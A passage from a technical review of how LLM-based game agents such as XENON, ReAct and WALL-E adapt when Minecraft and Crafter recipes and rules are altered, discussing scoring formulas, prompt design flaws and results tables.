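The trained model's drop from 27 to 15 in the altered game is larger than chance would usually produce. Chance could explain its gain from 23 to 27 in the standard game, so it is unclear whether the extra training helped even there. The original Llama model also did worse in the altered game, which suggests that memorized standard recipes had been giving it some help.

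Yu and Lu don't separate the recipes they changed from those they left alone, so the scores of 15 and 16 don't show whether the training did harm in the altered game. The trained model may have done better on unchanged recipes and worse on changed ones, with the two effects cancelling out. Separate scores would show whether learning the old recipes had made the model less likely to use new ones.

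The smaller Llama model scored 5 in the standard game and 0 in the altered one. Yu and Lu use this result to argue that a model must be able to reason as well as know recipes. Their table doesn't include the same model without the extra training, so readers can't tell whether the training helped or hurt it.

The answer format may also have contributed to its failures. MC-QA trains a model to list item names inside curly brackets. ADAM's prompt also requires curly brackets, but with letters instead of names and a semicolon between the causes and the effects. The posted code rejects any answer without that semicolon. A small model that had learned the MC-QA format could therefore fail even if it had worked out the right ingredients.

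## Systematic rule changes in a text simulator

ADAM had few trials in the altered game, and outdated error messages may have misled the agent it was compared with. Lee and colleagues avoided both problems by testing agents in a text version of Minecraft, where they could change the rules in graded steps and repeat each run 15 times. Their own agent, XENON, learned about 65 of 67 goals however many rules they changed. With prompted self-correction instead, the agent recovered from some changes to ingredients but almost no changes to actions.

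### Why use a text simulator

The simulator, MC-TextWorld, follows the rules of Minecraft 1.16.5 but has no landscape to explore. The agent reads its inventory as text and writes actions such as "mine diamond". If it has the right tool and mining is the correct action, it gets the diamond at once. Lee and colleagues call this a perfect controller, because any failure comes from the plan.

In the full game, a weak controller can hide the difference between a good planner and a bad one. Lee and colleagues ran a planner that always produced correct plans in MineRL, a research version of Minecraft, with STEVE-1 as the controller. The agent reached 27% of its iron goals and none of its gold or diamond goals, because STEVE-1 couldn't find enough rare ore. *MineEvolve* similarly reports that replacing a small model, Qwen3.5-Flash, with GPT-5.5 in the *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* agent raised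 its overall success rate only from 29% to 32%.

The controller can also make a reasonable strategy look ineffective. Lee and colleagues adapted ADAM so that, before trying to make anything new, it gathers eight of every material it has already used. In MineRL, STEVE-1 never collected more than seven units of gold in an episode, so this version of ADAM never tried to make a new item.

A perfect controller makes searching unrealistically easy. An agent can collect a pile of spare materials in a few steps, while gathering them in the full game might take most of an episode. XENON relies on spare materials to discover new recipes, so it would probably do worse with altered rules in MineRL, where Lee and colleagues did not test them.

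### The changes and the score

Every agent started with an empty inventory and had 3,000 steps to learn how to make the same 67 goal items that Lee and colleagues had used to audit the model's guesses. The agents chose their own next goal and received only binary feedback.

Lee and colleagues changed the rules in two ways, separately and together:

- **Ingredients.** They replaced one required item with another drawn at random from a pool, as in the example of a stone pickaxe made with coal.
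- **Actions.** They kept the ingredients but changed the correct action from crafting to mining or smelting. An agent with everything it needs for a wooden sword might now have to "smelt" the sword.

The changes came in three levels, each adding to the one before. The number of goals an agent could obtain from its starting knowledge fell from 16 to 14 at level one, 11 at level two and 9 at level three. Level three changed the rules for seven items, which matches the drop from 16 to 9, so Lee and colleagues seem to have changed rules the agents already knew. That avoids much of the problem of altering recipes the agents never knew.

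Most of that starting knowledge came from three hand-written plans, though, rather than from the model. The plans, for an iron sword, a golden sword and a diamond, cover ten of the 67 goals, including the furnace and the wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, so only about six of the 16 could have come from the model's guesses. An altered recipe in these tests may therefore contradict something a person wrote into the graph, and Lee and colleagues don't report whether the model would have recalled the same recipe by itself.

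They measured learning with experienced graph accuracy (EGA), the share of goals whose requirements the agent has learned exactly:

EGA = (1/67) × Σ 1[R(v, Ĝ) = R(v, G*)]

The sum runs over the 67 goals. R(v, Ĝ) is the list of items and quantities that the agent's graph gives for goal v, and R(v, G*) is the list that the game uses. The bracket is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 otherwise. An agent whose graph lists four coal for a stone pickaxe gets no credit for that goal if the game requires three.

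The formula doesn't include actions, but Lee and colleagues describe the score in their conference slides as the share of items for which the agent has learned both the requirements and the action. The difference matters when only the actions change, because the agent's old ingredient lists are still correct.

### How XENON finds a new rule

After a failure, XENON checks the actions before the ingredients, dropping each action for an item once its failures outnumber its successes by two.

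If no action has worked for an item yet, the language model still chooses one from a list, and XENON leaves the dropped actions off that list. The slides give an example in which mining has failed twice, crafting once and smelting never, so XENON offers the model only crafting and smelting. Once an action works, XENON reuses it without consulting the model.

Once it has dropped all three actions, XENON discards the ingredient list, resets the counts and builds a new list without querying the model. It combines the requirements of the three items it has already obtained whose names are most similar to the target item's. The new list requires one of each tool or workstation and several of each material, and the quantity of materials rises by two with every revision.

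After repeatedly failing to make an item, XENON stops looking for similar items and gathers eight of every material it has ever used up in making something. It then tries to make the item again. It also revises the recipes of any items that depend on this one, in case this one doesn't exist.

Suppose the stone pickaxe now takes three coal and two sticks, but XENON starts with the standard recipe and has already made torches, which use up coal. It gathers cobblestone and sticks, then fails twice each at crafting, mining and smelting the pickaxe. Next, it looks for items with similar names and may find the wooden pickaxe, the stone sword and the stone shovel. Together, these require planks, cobblestone, sticks and a crafting table but no coal, so the new list of requirements fails too.

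Another revision adds more of the same materials and also fails. XENON then gathers eight of everything it has used, including coal, and crafting succeeds, so it learns the new recipe. With the settings Lee and colleagues chose, this takes about 18 failures.

XENON, like ADAM, never has to single out coal as a possible problem, because the craft action names only the product. But XENON has to collect the materials first, which ADAM does not.

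XENON's search by name also uses some prior knowledge. It compares names with Sentence-BERT, a small language model that converts text into numbers so that a program can measure how similar two phrases are. This helps in standard Minecraft because items with similar names often have similar recipes. For example, every stone tool takes cobblestone and sticks. A randomly chosen replacement ingredient has no such link to the item's name, so the recipes of similarly named items can supply the unchanged ingredients but will include the new one only by luck.

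The final step, gathering everything, therefore probably finds many of the altered ingredients, although Lee and colleagues don't report how often XENON reached that step. It can still miss ingredients, because XENON gathers only materials it has used before. In MineRL, the agent never used redstone in a recipe, so it never proposed redstone as an ingredient and learned none of the six redstone goals, but in the text simulator it learned all six in every run.

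Ruling out every action first also becomes slow when there are many actions. XENON took about 1,400 steps to finish learning the 67 goals with the original three actions, and about 10,000 steps after Lee and colleagues added others, such as "harvest" and "hunt", for a total of 45.

### Results with altered rules

Lee and colleagues compared XENON with four other agents. One used prompted self-correction for both ingredients and actions. Two were their adapted versions of DECKARD and ADAM. The fourth, RAND, has a fixed graph and no memory of which actions worked. XENON's EGA stayed at about 0.97 at every level of change, while the other four agents' scores fell as more rules changed.

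These agents differ in several ways, including how they choose their next goal. To find out which parts of XENON mattered, Lee and colleagues replaced its two correction methods one at a time. The table shows EGA after 3,000 steps under the standard rules and under the level-three changes.

| Correction of ingredients | Correction of actions | Standard rules | Ingredients changed | Actions changed | Both changed |
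|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON's rules | XENON's rules | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| XENON's rules | prompted | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| XENON's rules | none | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| prompted | XENON's rules | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| none | XENON's rules | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| none | none | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Without ingredient correction, the score falls from 0.53 to 0.13, or from about 36 goals reached to 9. Lee and colleagues changed only seven items, so at least 20 of the 27 goals the agent no longer reached kept their original recipes. The agent failed at these because they depended on something it could no longer make.

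Nine is also the number of goals an agent could obtain from its starting knowledge at level three. With the standard rules, the agent obtained well over the 16 goals its starting knowledge allowed, probably because it sometimes had the missing ingredient left over from an earlier goal. With the altered rules, it seems to have got stuck too early to build up useful leftovers.

When the agent corrects ingredients through prompting, the score falls from 0.57 to 0.30, or from about 38 goals to 20. Lee and colleagues conclude that prompting a model to correct itself is ineffective when the rules conflict with its parametric knowledge. Their evidence is that the agent that used prompting for both ingredients and actions had no significant advantage over DECKARD.

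That conclusion is too strong for ingredients. When ingredients were altered and XENON's rules handled the actions, prompting raised the agent's total from 9 goals to about 20, compared with a gain of only two or three under the standard rules. The model may not have corrected many recipes, though, because correcting the stone pickaxe alone could make many other goals possible again.

The agent that relied on prompting throughout may have missed this benefit because it couldn't identify which part of a failed plan was wrong. If it responded to a bad ingredient list by switching from crafting to smelting, even a correct list would fail on the next attempt. It also chose its goals at random, whereas XENON starts with those that seem easiest.

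The evidence against prompting is much stronger for actions. Prompted correction raised the score from 0.84 to 0.93 under the standard rules, but when the actions changed, the score was 0.12, the same as with no correction of actions. This should have been the easier problem because there are only three actions, so an agent whose crafting failed could find the right one by trying the other two.

An agent that misjudges the cause of a failure can also damage what it already knows. When only the actions changed, an agent with no correction scored 0.19, while one that corrected ingredients with XENON's method but did not correct actions scored 0.12. The second agent probably discarded correct ingredient lists because it was using them with the wrong action.

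### What the model saw when it failed

Lee and colleagues print their self-correction prompts and some of the model's answers. In the iron nugget example, the model repeated its wrong recipe although the agent was carrying iron ingots. The prompt also listed verified recipes for three similar items. Two of these, the iron pickaxe and the iron shovel, use iron ingots, a further hint that the model did not follow.

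The model then had to choose an action. Mining had just failed, and its options were mining, crafting and smelting. It chose mining again.

In another example, the model had proposed making charcoal from eight oak logs, and the agent had failed to craft it. Players make charcoal by smelting logs in a furnace, so the model had the main ingredient right but left out the furnace and fuel. The model answered with eight oak logs again. The similar items in this prompt were coal, the furnace and the diamond. Players make none of these by smelting, so this prompt was less helpful than the one for the iron nugget.

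A related prompt about charcoal appears to contain a mistake by its designers. It gives mining an iron nugget as the failed plan, and also lists that plan among the options for getting charcoal. The model's explanation for the failure was that it already had enough charcoal. This is a poor explanation, but no good one was available because the plan had nothing to do with charcoal.

The wording of the prompts may have made the model more likely to repeat itself. The ingredient prompt includes the failed list, a note that the attempt was unsuccessful and a request for the required items. It doesn't include a statement that the list is wrong or a request for a different one. A small model could repeat the list by copying it from the prompt, whether or not it had learned the recipe in training.

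The action prompt has a more serious problem for tests with altered rules. It includes two solved examples of how to explain a failure. Both are correct in the standard game, but either could be false once the rules change. In one, the player can't smelt a wooden pickaxe and should craft it instead. In the other, the player fails to craft a stone pickaxe because they lack cobblestone.

Lee and colleagues report using the same prompts in the experiment that replaced XENON's parts, and they don't mention changing these examples. If the wooden pickaxe now had to be smelted, the prompt contradicted the new rule, as Voyager's outdated error messages may have done. The score of 0.12 alone therefore doesn't show that the model was relying on its training.

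The altered actions also conflict with ordinary knowledge about tools, not just with Minecraft's rules. Even a model trained on no text about the game would predict that people assemble a pickaxe rather than mine one. A model's not trying to mine one could come from this knowledge, together with examples in the prompt where similar items were crafted.

The model also chose actions poorly under the standard rules. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues gave agents the correct dependency graph and asked them to make redstone items. When prompted to correct itself, the model never succeeded within the 300-step limit. An agent that chose actions at random, but avoided those that had repeatedly failed, did well when there were only three actions to choose from. The model's failure with altered actions may therefore reflect a general difficulty in learning from failures rather than a specific tendency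 to stick to the standard rules.

Prompted self-correction worked better in a simpler setting, a text-based cooking game that Lee and colleagues also used. In this game, the agent has to work out, for example, that frying a pepper means using the "cook" action with a stove. With prompted self-correction, the same model completed 75% of the tasks, compared with 9% for the DECKARD version and 100% for XENON. The model could evidently revise some wrong answers after failures, but the correct answers in the cooking game fit common sense, while those in the altered Minecraft tests often contradict it.

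### When the rules change halfway through

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues had the agents play by the standard rules for 1,500 steps and by the level-three changes for the remaining 1,500. They told the agents which seven items had new rules, but not what the rules were. The table shows the share of the seven that each agent relearned.

| Agent | Ingredients changed | Actions changed | Both changed |
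|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompted self-correction | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ADAM, adapted | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DECKARD, adapted | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RAND | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The 0.80 for prompted self-correction looks surprisingly good, since the same agent did only about as well as DECKARD in the earlier results. The results differ partly because this table counts only the seven changed items, while EGA covers all 67 goals and falls further when one missing tool blocks many others. An agent could relearn five of the seven items and still have a low EGA if it never relearned how to make the stone pickaxe.

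The agents also had a head start because they had played for 1,500 steps before the rules changed and had probably kept their tools and spare materials. An agent that has a stone pickaxe can still mine iron after the pickaxe recipe changes. If it also happens to be carrying the new ingredient, it can make the item by following the old recipe and then record what the game used.

This probably explains much of the contrast, because even the agents that couldn't revise their guesses relearned some recipes. DECKARD relearned about half of the seven, and RAND about two. The adapted ADAM, which collects some of every material it has used instead of asking the model for a recipe, did slightly better than prompted self-correction.

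The remaining gap between 0.49 for DECKARD and 0.80 for prompted self-correction suggests that the model did help. The warning about which items had changed may have made correction easier, because without it a failure could also have meant a shortage of materials or a wrong action. The prompts could also include more verified recipes after 1,500 steps than at the start of a run. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the experiment without the warning or with an empty inventory after the switch, so the size of each effect is unknown.

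The warning may have helped XENON as well. If XENON had already crafted an item 20 times, it would have to fail 22 times before it dropped crafting as an action for that item, unless the warning reset the count. Lee and colleagues don't say whether it did. In an environment that changes without notice, XENON could be slowest to update the rules it has used most.

Only XENON relearned any items whose actions had changed. ADAM and DECKARD could not, because they store actions that have worked and have no way to drop them. The agent using prompted self-correction could choose a different action and had been told which items to reconsider, but it still relearned none. This matches the result from the tests where the rules were altered from the start, and the solved examples in the prompt could have misled the model in both.

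### Would a stronger model do better?

All of these results on prompted correction come from small models. Lee and colleagues mostly used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has seven billion parameters, and ran one comparison with Phi-4-mini, which has about four billion. XENON's score stayed nearly perfect with the smaller model, even with one hand-written plan instead of three. The score of the agent that used prompted self-correction dropped substantially with the smaller model and fewer plans.

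XENON's success is therefore evidence about its correction rules, but only weak evidence about the model inside it. Prompted correction depends much more on the model, so it might work considerably better with a larger one. No one appears to have published a test of a leading 2026 model on these altered rules. *MineEvolve* used planners as strong as GPT-5.5 and gave them more informative feedback, including the type of failure, but it kept the standard recipes.

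Experiments outside Minecraft suggest that stronger models can still struggle when familiar rules change. *SciGame* (2026) had models work out both real and altered scientific laws from data. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 16.7% of the altered laws in one set and 1.7% in another, even when it wasn't limited to a fixed set of observations. The paper suggests that familiar laws may keep models from accepting the altered ones.

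Some of the difficulty may lie in gathering useful evidence. Without the fixed observations, the score of GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, fell from 8.3% to 1.4% on altered laws and from 20.8% to 6.9% on real laws in the same set, where its prior knowledge should have helped. Working out a scientific law is also much harder than choosing between three actions, so these scores don't mean that GPT-6 Astra would keep trying to make a stone pickaxe from cobblestone.

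Stronger models still seem to benefit from keeping corrections outside the model. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that stores rules about its environment and uses a rule only after later evidence has confirmed it. If new observations contradict the rule, the agent narrows it or stops using it. The agent recovered from unannounced rule changes in MiniGrid, a simple grid-based game, whereas Lee and colleagues had told their agents which items to relearn.

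The same approach also helped in ALFWorld, a household-task text game whose rules mostly match models' existing knowledge. GPT-5.4 completed 76% of tasks with the stored rules and 45% without them. An agent can therefore gain from an external record of what works even when its model's existing knowledge is mostly right, and this may explain some of XENON's advantage over prompted correction.

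## Altered rules in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game that Danijar Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021). The player explores a 64-by-64 grid, sees only a small part of it at a time, and tries to unlock 22 achievements, such as placing a table, making an iron pickaxe and collecting a diamond.

Crafter is easy for researchers to edit because its code is plain Python. Modifying Minecraft research environments often takes substantial engineering, according to *CrafterDojo* (2025), which presents a set of research tools for Crafter. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) changed much more than Crafter's recipes. In their worlds, trees can yield stone, cows can attack and lava can quench thirst. Unlike XENON's text simulator, Mars has a landscape, so agents must also find materials and stay alive.

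Agents built on GPT-4 lost roughly 40% to 80% of their score when the rules for materials and building changed. In another altered world, giving an agent the rules in writing removed much, but not all, of its disadvantage.

### What changes and what stays the same

Tang and colleagues made three kinds of change. Terrain changes affect where things are and which ground is safe to walk on. Survival changes affect creatures, food and drink. Task-dependency changes, which are the closest to altered recipes, affect what a block yields, which tool the player needs to mine it, and what materials a table or furnace requires. Seven altered worlds cover each kind of change alone, each pair, and all three together.

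The table compares the standard rules with those of the world where only task dependencies change.

| To get | Standard Crafter | Altered world |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | mine a tree by hand | mine grass by hand |
| Stone | mine stone with a wooden pickaxe | mine a tree with an iron pickaxe |
| Coal | mine coal with a wooden pickaxe | mine diamond by hand |
| Iron | mine iron with a stone pickaxe | mine coal with a wooden pickaxe |
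| Diamond | mine diamond with an iron pickaxe | mine stone by hand |
| Table | 2 wood | 2 diamonds |
| Furnace | 4 stone | 4 iron |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 wood, near a table | the same |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 wood, 1 stone, near a table | the same materials, near a table and a furnace |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 wood, 1 coal, 1 iron, near a table and a furnace | the same materials, near a table |

Tang and colleagues kept the raw materials for the pickaxes the same because a tool's name usually reveals what it is made of. A model that recites the ingredients of a stone pickaxe will therefore be right about them, but wrong about where to find stone.

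The new sources also change the order of play. The player first mines two stone blocks by hand to get two diamonds for the table, then collects wood from grass to make a wooden pickaxe. The player uses that pickaxe to get iron from coal blocks, collects coal from diamond blocks by hand, and makes an iron pickaxe. The stone pickaxe comes after the iron one because stone now comes from trees, which only an iron pickaxe can cut.

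An agent that follows the usual order will look for a tree and then fail to cut it. Looking for a tree is also common sense, so Mars tests whether an agent can set aside common sense as well as its knowledge of the game.

GPT-4 knew most of the standard rules. It answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter correctly, so most of the changes probably contradicted something it had learned. The agents' prompts also described the game as new and "counter-commonsense", with some mechanics that differed from Minecraft, but did not list the differences.

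### Keeping every world solvable

Random changes can easily make a game impossible. If mining wood required a wooden pickaxe, for example, the player could never make the first one. Tang and colleagues represented the achievements and their requirements as a tree and had a program search it for a workable route to each achievement.

Tang and colleagues' general rule for tools is that a flammable material requires a furnace as well as a table. Wood is flammable in the world described above, yet the wooden pickaxe needs only a table. They don't explain this exception, but without it the player could never make the pickaxe, because the furnace takes iron and the player can't get iron without a wooden pickaxe.

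A second program checked that players could physically reach what they needed. Suppose stone lies inside a ring of diamonds, the player can't walk over either, and the player must mine stone before mining diamonds. Each rule may be reasonable by itself, but together they leave the player stuck outside the ring.

A third check simulated a player unlocking every achievement to make sure that materials would not run out. Counting the blocks on the map would not have been enough, because mining one block can leave another kind behind. Tang and colleagues also introduced no new objects, gave each tool a use, and made sure that the player could regain any health, food or drink they lost.

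Skilled Crafter players then tried the seven altered worlds. After five episodes of practice, they earned rewards of 16 to 18, out of about 22 for unlocking all 22 achievements. They also knew the standard rules, but this did not stop them from adapting.

### How the agents did

Tang and colleagues measured performance in two ways. The reward adds one point for each achievement the agent unlocks in an episode and adds or subtracts 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost. The score combines success rates across many episodes:

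S = exp((1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i. The logarithm gives rare achievements a lot of weight. Raising a success rate from 0% to 1% adds about as much to the sum as raising one from 50% to 100%. With only nine trials, a single success on an achievement the agent had never unlocked would raise a score of 8.0 to about 9.1, so small differences in score mean little.

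Most of the agents used GPT-4. ReAct had access only to its recent steps. The "skill library" agent uses a simplified version of Voyager's approach, making plans of several steps and saving those that work. "Induction from reflection" adds written rules to the skill library. Both of these agents had five learning episodes before the test. The table gives the agents' scores alongside those of DreamerV3, which learns from images through trial and reward.

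| World | ReAct | Skill library | Induction from reflection | DreamerV3, retrained in each world | DreamerV3, trained only in standard Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.0 | 8.3 | 13.0 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Terrain | 7.6 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 13.0 | 6.8 |
| Survival | 8.0 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 8.7 |
| Task dependency | 4.6 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 12.1 | 3.4 |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 3.8 |
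| Terrain and task | 3.8 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Survival and task | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 15.9 | 2.3 |
| All three | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

Changing only terrain or only survival rules did little harm to the GPT-4 agents in the table, and the agent with the skill library scored higher in those worlds than in the standard one. Changing task dependencies lowered all of their scores. The score of Reflexion, another GPT-4 agent, fell from 5.3 to 2.2.

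The retrained DreamerV3's scores give a rough idea of how hard each world is for an agent without habits from the standard rules. They don't measure quick adaptation, because the agent had a million steps of practice in each world. In the world with survival and task changes, its score was slightly higher than in standard Crafter, although its reward fell from 11.5 to 9.6. ReAct's score in the same world fell from 8.0 to 1.3, which is hard to explain by the world's difficulty alone. But in the world with all three changes, even the retrained DreamerV3 scored only 4.0, so difficulty probably explains more of the other agents' failure there.

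ReAct's performance may have collapsed because its prior knowledge led to wrong actions, or because that knowledge no longer helped and the agent had very little practice in an unfamiliar world. Comparing it with DreamerV3 does not distinguish between these explanations, because DreamerV3 had enough practice to do without such knowledge.

The version of DreamerV3 trained only in standard Crafter is a fairer test of adaptation. Its score fell from 14.2 to 3.4 in the task-dependency world, slightly below ReAct's, and it did worse in every other altered world than in standard Crafter. It had never read a wiki or a guide, so an agent can fail under altered rules because of habits learned from play, even without any memory of text.

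### When a memory of successes does harm

In standard Crafter, the skill library and ReAct earned similar rewards, 8.0 and 7.7. In the task-dependency world, the skill library earned 1.5 and ReAct earned 5.0, even though only the skill library had five episodes to learn. Its memory seems to have helped slightly in standard Crafter but hurt in the altered world.

Tang and colleagues print two of the agent's saved plans for collecting wood in that world. Both plans are to mine a tree, but mining a tree there requires an iron pickaxe and yields stone. They infer that the agent planned to mine a tree, hit grass by accident and received wood. The system marked the plan as successful and saved it because the goal was to collect wood.

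The error arises because one part of the agent writes the plan and another carries it out. The outcome was real, but the saved text described something the agent had not done. Voyager's library is less prone to this mistake because it saves the program that ran. The Crafter agent's skill library also kept no record of failed plans, so its memory held no evidence against the tree.

ReAct had no library of stored plans to rely on. If it mined grass and got wood, it could use that result to choose its next steps until the observation passed out of its short memory. Tang and colleagues suggest that choosing one step at a time also makes ReAct more adaptable than an agent committed to a longer plan. Their comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the stored plans and how much from planning further ahead.

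The skill library collected diamonds more often in the task-dependency world than in the standard one, because mining stone by hand was enough to get them. It still rarely placed a table, which required two diamonds. A higher success rate in an altered world can therefore mean that the new rule is easy to find by chance, even when the agent does not use what it found.

### Rules the agent never found

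Induction from reflection addresses the missing record of failures. Whenever the agent finishes a subgoal, fails or runs out of time, the language model reviews what happened and writes down a possible rule of the game. The agent can consult these rules when choosing tasks, making plans and carrying them out.

With this addition, the score rose from 1.5 to 6.9 in the task-dependency world and from 8.3 to 13.0 in standard Crafter. Because the score also rose in standard Crafter, part of the benefit comes from having useful notes rather than from overriding wrong beliefs. The agent still scored nearly 50% lower in the task-dependency world than in standard Crafter.

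Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the rules the agent had written with the true ones. After five episodes, the agent had found at most 28% of the true rules, and at most 68% of the rules it had written were correct. It found terrain rules most easily and task-dependency rules least easily. The 28% is a share of all the true rules, including those the agent had no chance to observe, so it measures exploration as well as reasoning.

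The agent missed some rules because it never tested them. In the task-dependency world, mining diamond by hand yields coal. The model still expected to need an iron pickaxe, so it never tried without one and never saw the evidence that would have corrected this belief.

In other cases the agent had evidence of the altered rule and still got it wrong. It once mined a diamond block by accident and received coal, yet wrote that interacting with a diamond block collects the diamond. This is stronger evidence than a low score that the model relied on prior knowledge, because the coal was in the record it was reviewing.

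The prompt may have encouraged some mistakes. It contained solved examples of how to infer a rule. In one, the player mines stone for a long time without getting any, and the stated conclusion is that the player cannot mine stone by hand. An agent mining stone in the task-dependency world would also get no stone, but the same conclusion would be false because mining stone there yields diamonds. Tang and colleagues don't mention changing the examples between worlds.

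### Supplying the rules

An agent may fail in an altered world because it has not discovered the rules, or because it cannot apply rules that conflict with its prior knowledge. To separate these causes, Tang and colleagues put each world's rules in ReAct's prompt. They report this test for standard Crafter and for the world with both survival and task changes.

| ReAct | Standard world | Survival and task rules changed | Gap |
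|---|---|---|---|
| Score without rules | 8.0 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Score with rules | 11.6 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Reward without rules | 7.7 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| Reward with rules | 7.9 | 4.9 | 3.0 |

Supplying the rules to ReAct shrank the gap between its scores in the two worlds by nearly two-thirds, which suggests that most of the disadvantage came from not knowing them. The gap should have closed if ReAct's only problem had been discovering the rules, and stayed about the same if its only problem had been applying them.

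The rewards support a more cautious reading. The gap in reward shrank by only about half, and even when ReAct was given the rules, it achieved much less per episode in the altered world. The two measures differ because the score rises sharply when an agent occasionally unlocks something it had never unlocked before, whereas the reward reflects how much the agent achieves in a typical episode.

Part of the remaining three-point gap arises because this world is harder to survive in. Drinking water makes the player thirstier, lava relieves thirst, and the player needs a sapling to drink either, so staying alive takes more effort even for an agent that understands the rules. The retrained DreamerV3 earned 1.9 points less here than in standard Crafter, which gives a rough sense of how much of the gap could be due to the world itself. Because survival rules changed too, the test can't show how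 well ReAct would have applied altered crafting rules alone.

Examples from play show that the agent sometimes fails to apply rules. In one, after failing to make a wooden pickaxe, the agent correctly noted in its review that a table takes two diamonds. It then planned to mine grass for more wood, place the table and make the pickaxe. Getting wood from grass was also an altered rule, so the agent had evidently adopted that rule while ignoring the one about diamonds.

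Tang and colleagues also gave ReAct the standard Crafter rules in every world. In the task-dependency world, where those rules were wrong, its reward fell from 5.0 to 1.8. In standard Crafter, adding the rules made almost no difference.

GPT-4 already knew most of those rules, so seeing them in writing should have changed little if it had been planning entirely from memory. The large drop suggests that GPT-4 had been adapting to some extent without the outdated text. It also supports the suspicion that Voyager's outdated error messages, and not only GPT-4's memory, hurt the model's performance in the altered version of Minecraft.

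### Later agents on Mars

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) moved the rules out of the prompt and into code. Its agent has GPT-4 predict whether each action will succeed, then compares the predictions with what happened. The model uses the record of play to write rules about when actions fail and to build a graph of what each item requires. It also keeps a map of where things are.

The model then turns this knowledge into short Python functions, and the system keeps the ones that correct the most wrong predictions. During play, the functions check each action before the agent takes it. If a function's result differs from the model's prediction, the system uses the function's result, and the model gets an explanation and can propose another action.

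WALL-E 2.0 scored 20.3 in standard Crafter and 9.3 in the task-dependency world, using GPT-4, five learning episodes and nine trials, as in the original study. Induction from reflection had scored 13.0 and 6.9. The newer agent did better in both worlds, but both agents lost about half their score in the task-dependency world.

Zhou and colleagues report an average score of 15.3 for WALL-E 2.0, against 7.4 for induction from reflection. Judging by the published scores for each world, the 7.4 includes standard Crafter and the 15.3 does not. Across the seven altered worlds alone, the averages are about 15.2 and 6.6. Much of that gap comes from the survival world, where WALL-E 2.0 scored 50.8. In the four worlds with task changes, the averages are 4.9 and 4.2, and induction from reflection did better when terrain and task rules both changed.

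The agent's score depended heavily on how it used its rules. It averaged 7.4 when the functions were only included in its prompt, and 15.3 when they were used to check the model's predictions instead. This fits the results of the supplied-rules test, where the model did not always follow the rules it was given in writing.

Rules written as code can still depend on the model's memory. One of the printed functions checks whether the agent can craft a tool by calling the language model to find out which materials the tool requires. This works in Mars, where those materials never change. If the recipe for a stone pickaxe were changed to require coal, the function could reject the correct materials if the model gave the old recipe from memory.

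In *OntoAct*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) reran several of these agents on GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model, with extended reasoning turned off. Each agent played five test episodes per world. The table shows the scores. WALL-E's scores come from the team's own version of that agent.

| Agent | Standard world | Task dependency changed |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 31.9 | 3.3 |
| Reflexion | 13.7 | 4.5 |
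| Induction from reflection | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| WALL-E | 15.3 | 2.7 |
| OntoAct | 29.7 | 20.7 |

ReAct did far better in standard Crafter than it had with GPT-4, but no better in the task-dependency world. Its rewards followed the same pattern less dramatically, rising from 7.7 to 10.1 in the standard world and falling from 5.0 to 4.1 in the altered one. A more capable model can evidently improve at the familiar game without adapting better to new rules, although five episodes are few and the two studies' set-ups differed.

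WALL-E's low score is a reason to be careful when comparing agents across papers. WALL-E beat induction from reflection in the task-dependency world in Zhou and colleagues' tests but fell well behind in the rerun, possibly because it had gathered its own experience in the earlier tests, whereas in the rerun all the agents that learn from records used the same set.

OntoAct learns from those records before it plays. The model proposes general rules, and a separate program accepts only those that fit a predefined format and pass checks against the evidence. During play, the program blocks any action that breaks an accepted rule, and the model tries again. A version of ReAct that could search the records scored only 2.0 in the task-dependency world, so access to the records alone was not enough to produce OntoAct's result.

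The same study measured how often agents broke rules they had learned, using conditions about resources that both OntoAct and induction from reflection had stored correctly. Induction from reflection broke these conditions in 20 of 107 commands. OntoAct's model broke them in 70 of its 245 initial proposals, but the program caught all 70 before the agent acted. These errors don't necessarily come from memories of Minecraft, because a model can also fail to check its inventory. They do show that even a 2026 model can store a correct rule and still break it.

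With Luna set to medium reasoning effort, the average score across the seven altered worlds rose from 8.0 to 13.1 for ReAct, from 9.6 to 20.6 for induction from reflection, and from 15.9 to 23.0 for OntoAct. OntoAct's lead over induction from reflection narrowed from 6.3 points to 2.4, so it seems that a model that reasons more can do part of the checking program's work itself. Switching to GPT-5.6 Terra without reasoning also raised all three averages.

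No agent in the rerun coped with the world where all three kinds of rule changed. With Luna and no extended reasoning, the highest score there was 1.8.

The agent in *RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns standard Crafter first and separates general mechanisms, such as mining a block to get a material, from details, such as which material the block yields. In an altered world it keeps the mechanisms and treats the details as guesses to revise. If it expects wood and gets coal, it considers a different yield before it questions the mechanism. It accepts a revision only if the new version fits the whole episode better than the old one. Xiao and colleagues report that this approach adapts well to altered Mars worlds, but it can only handle changes that the mechanisms from standard Crafter can express.

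## Recipes supplied as text

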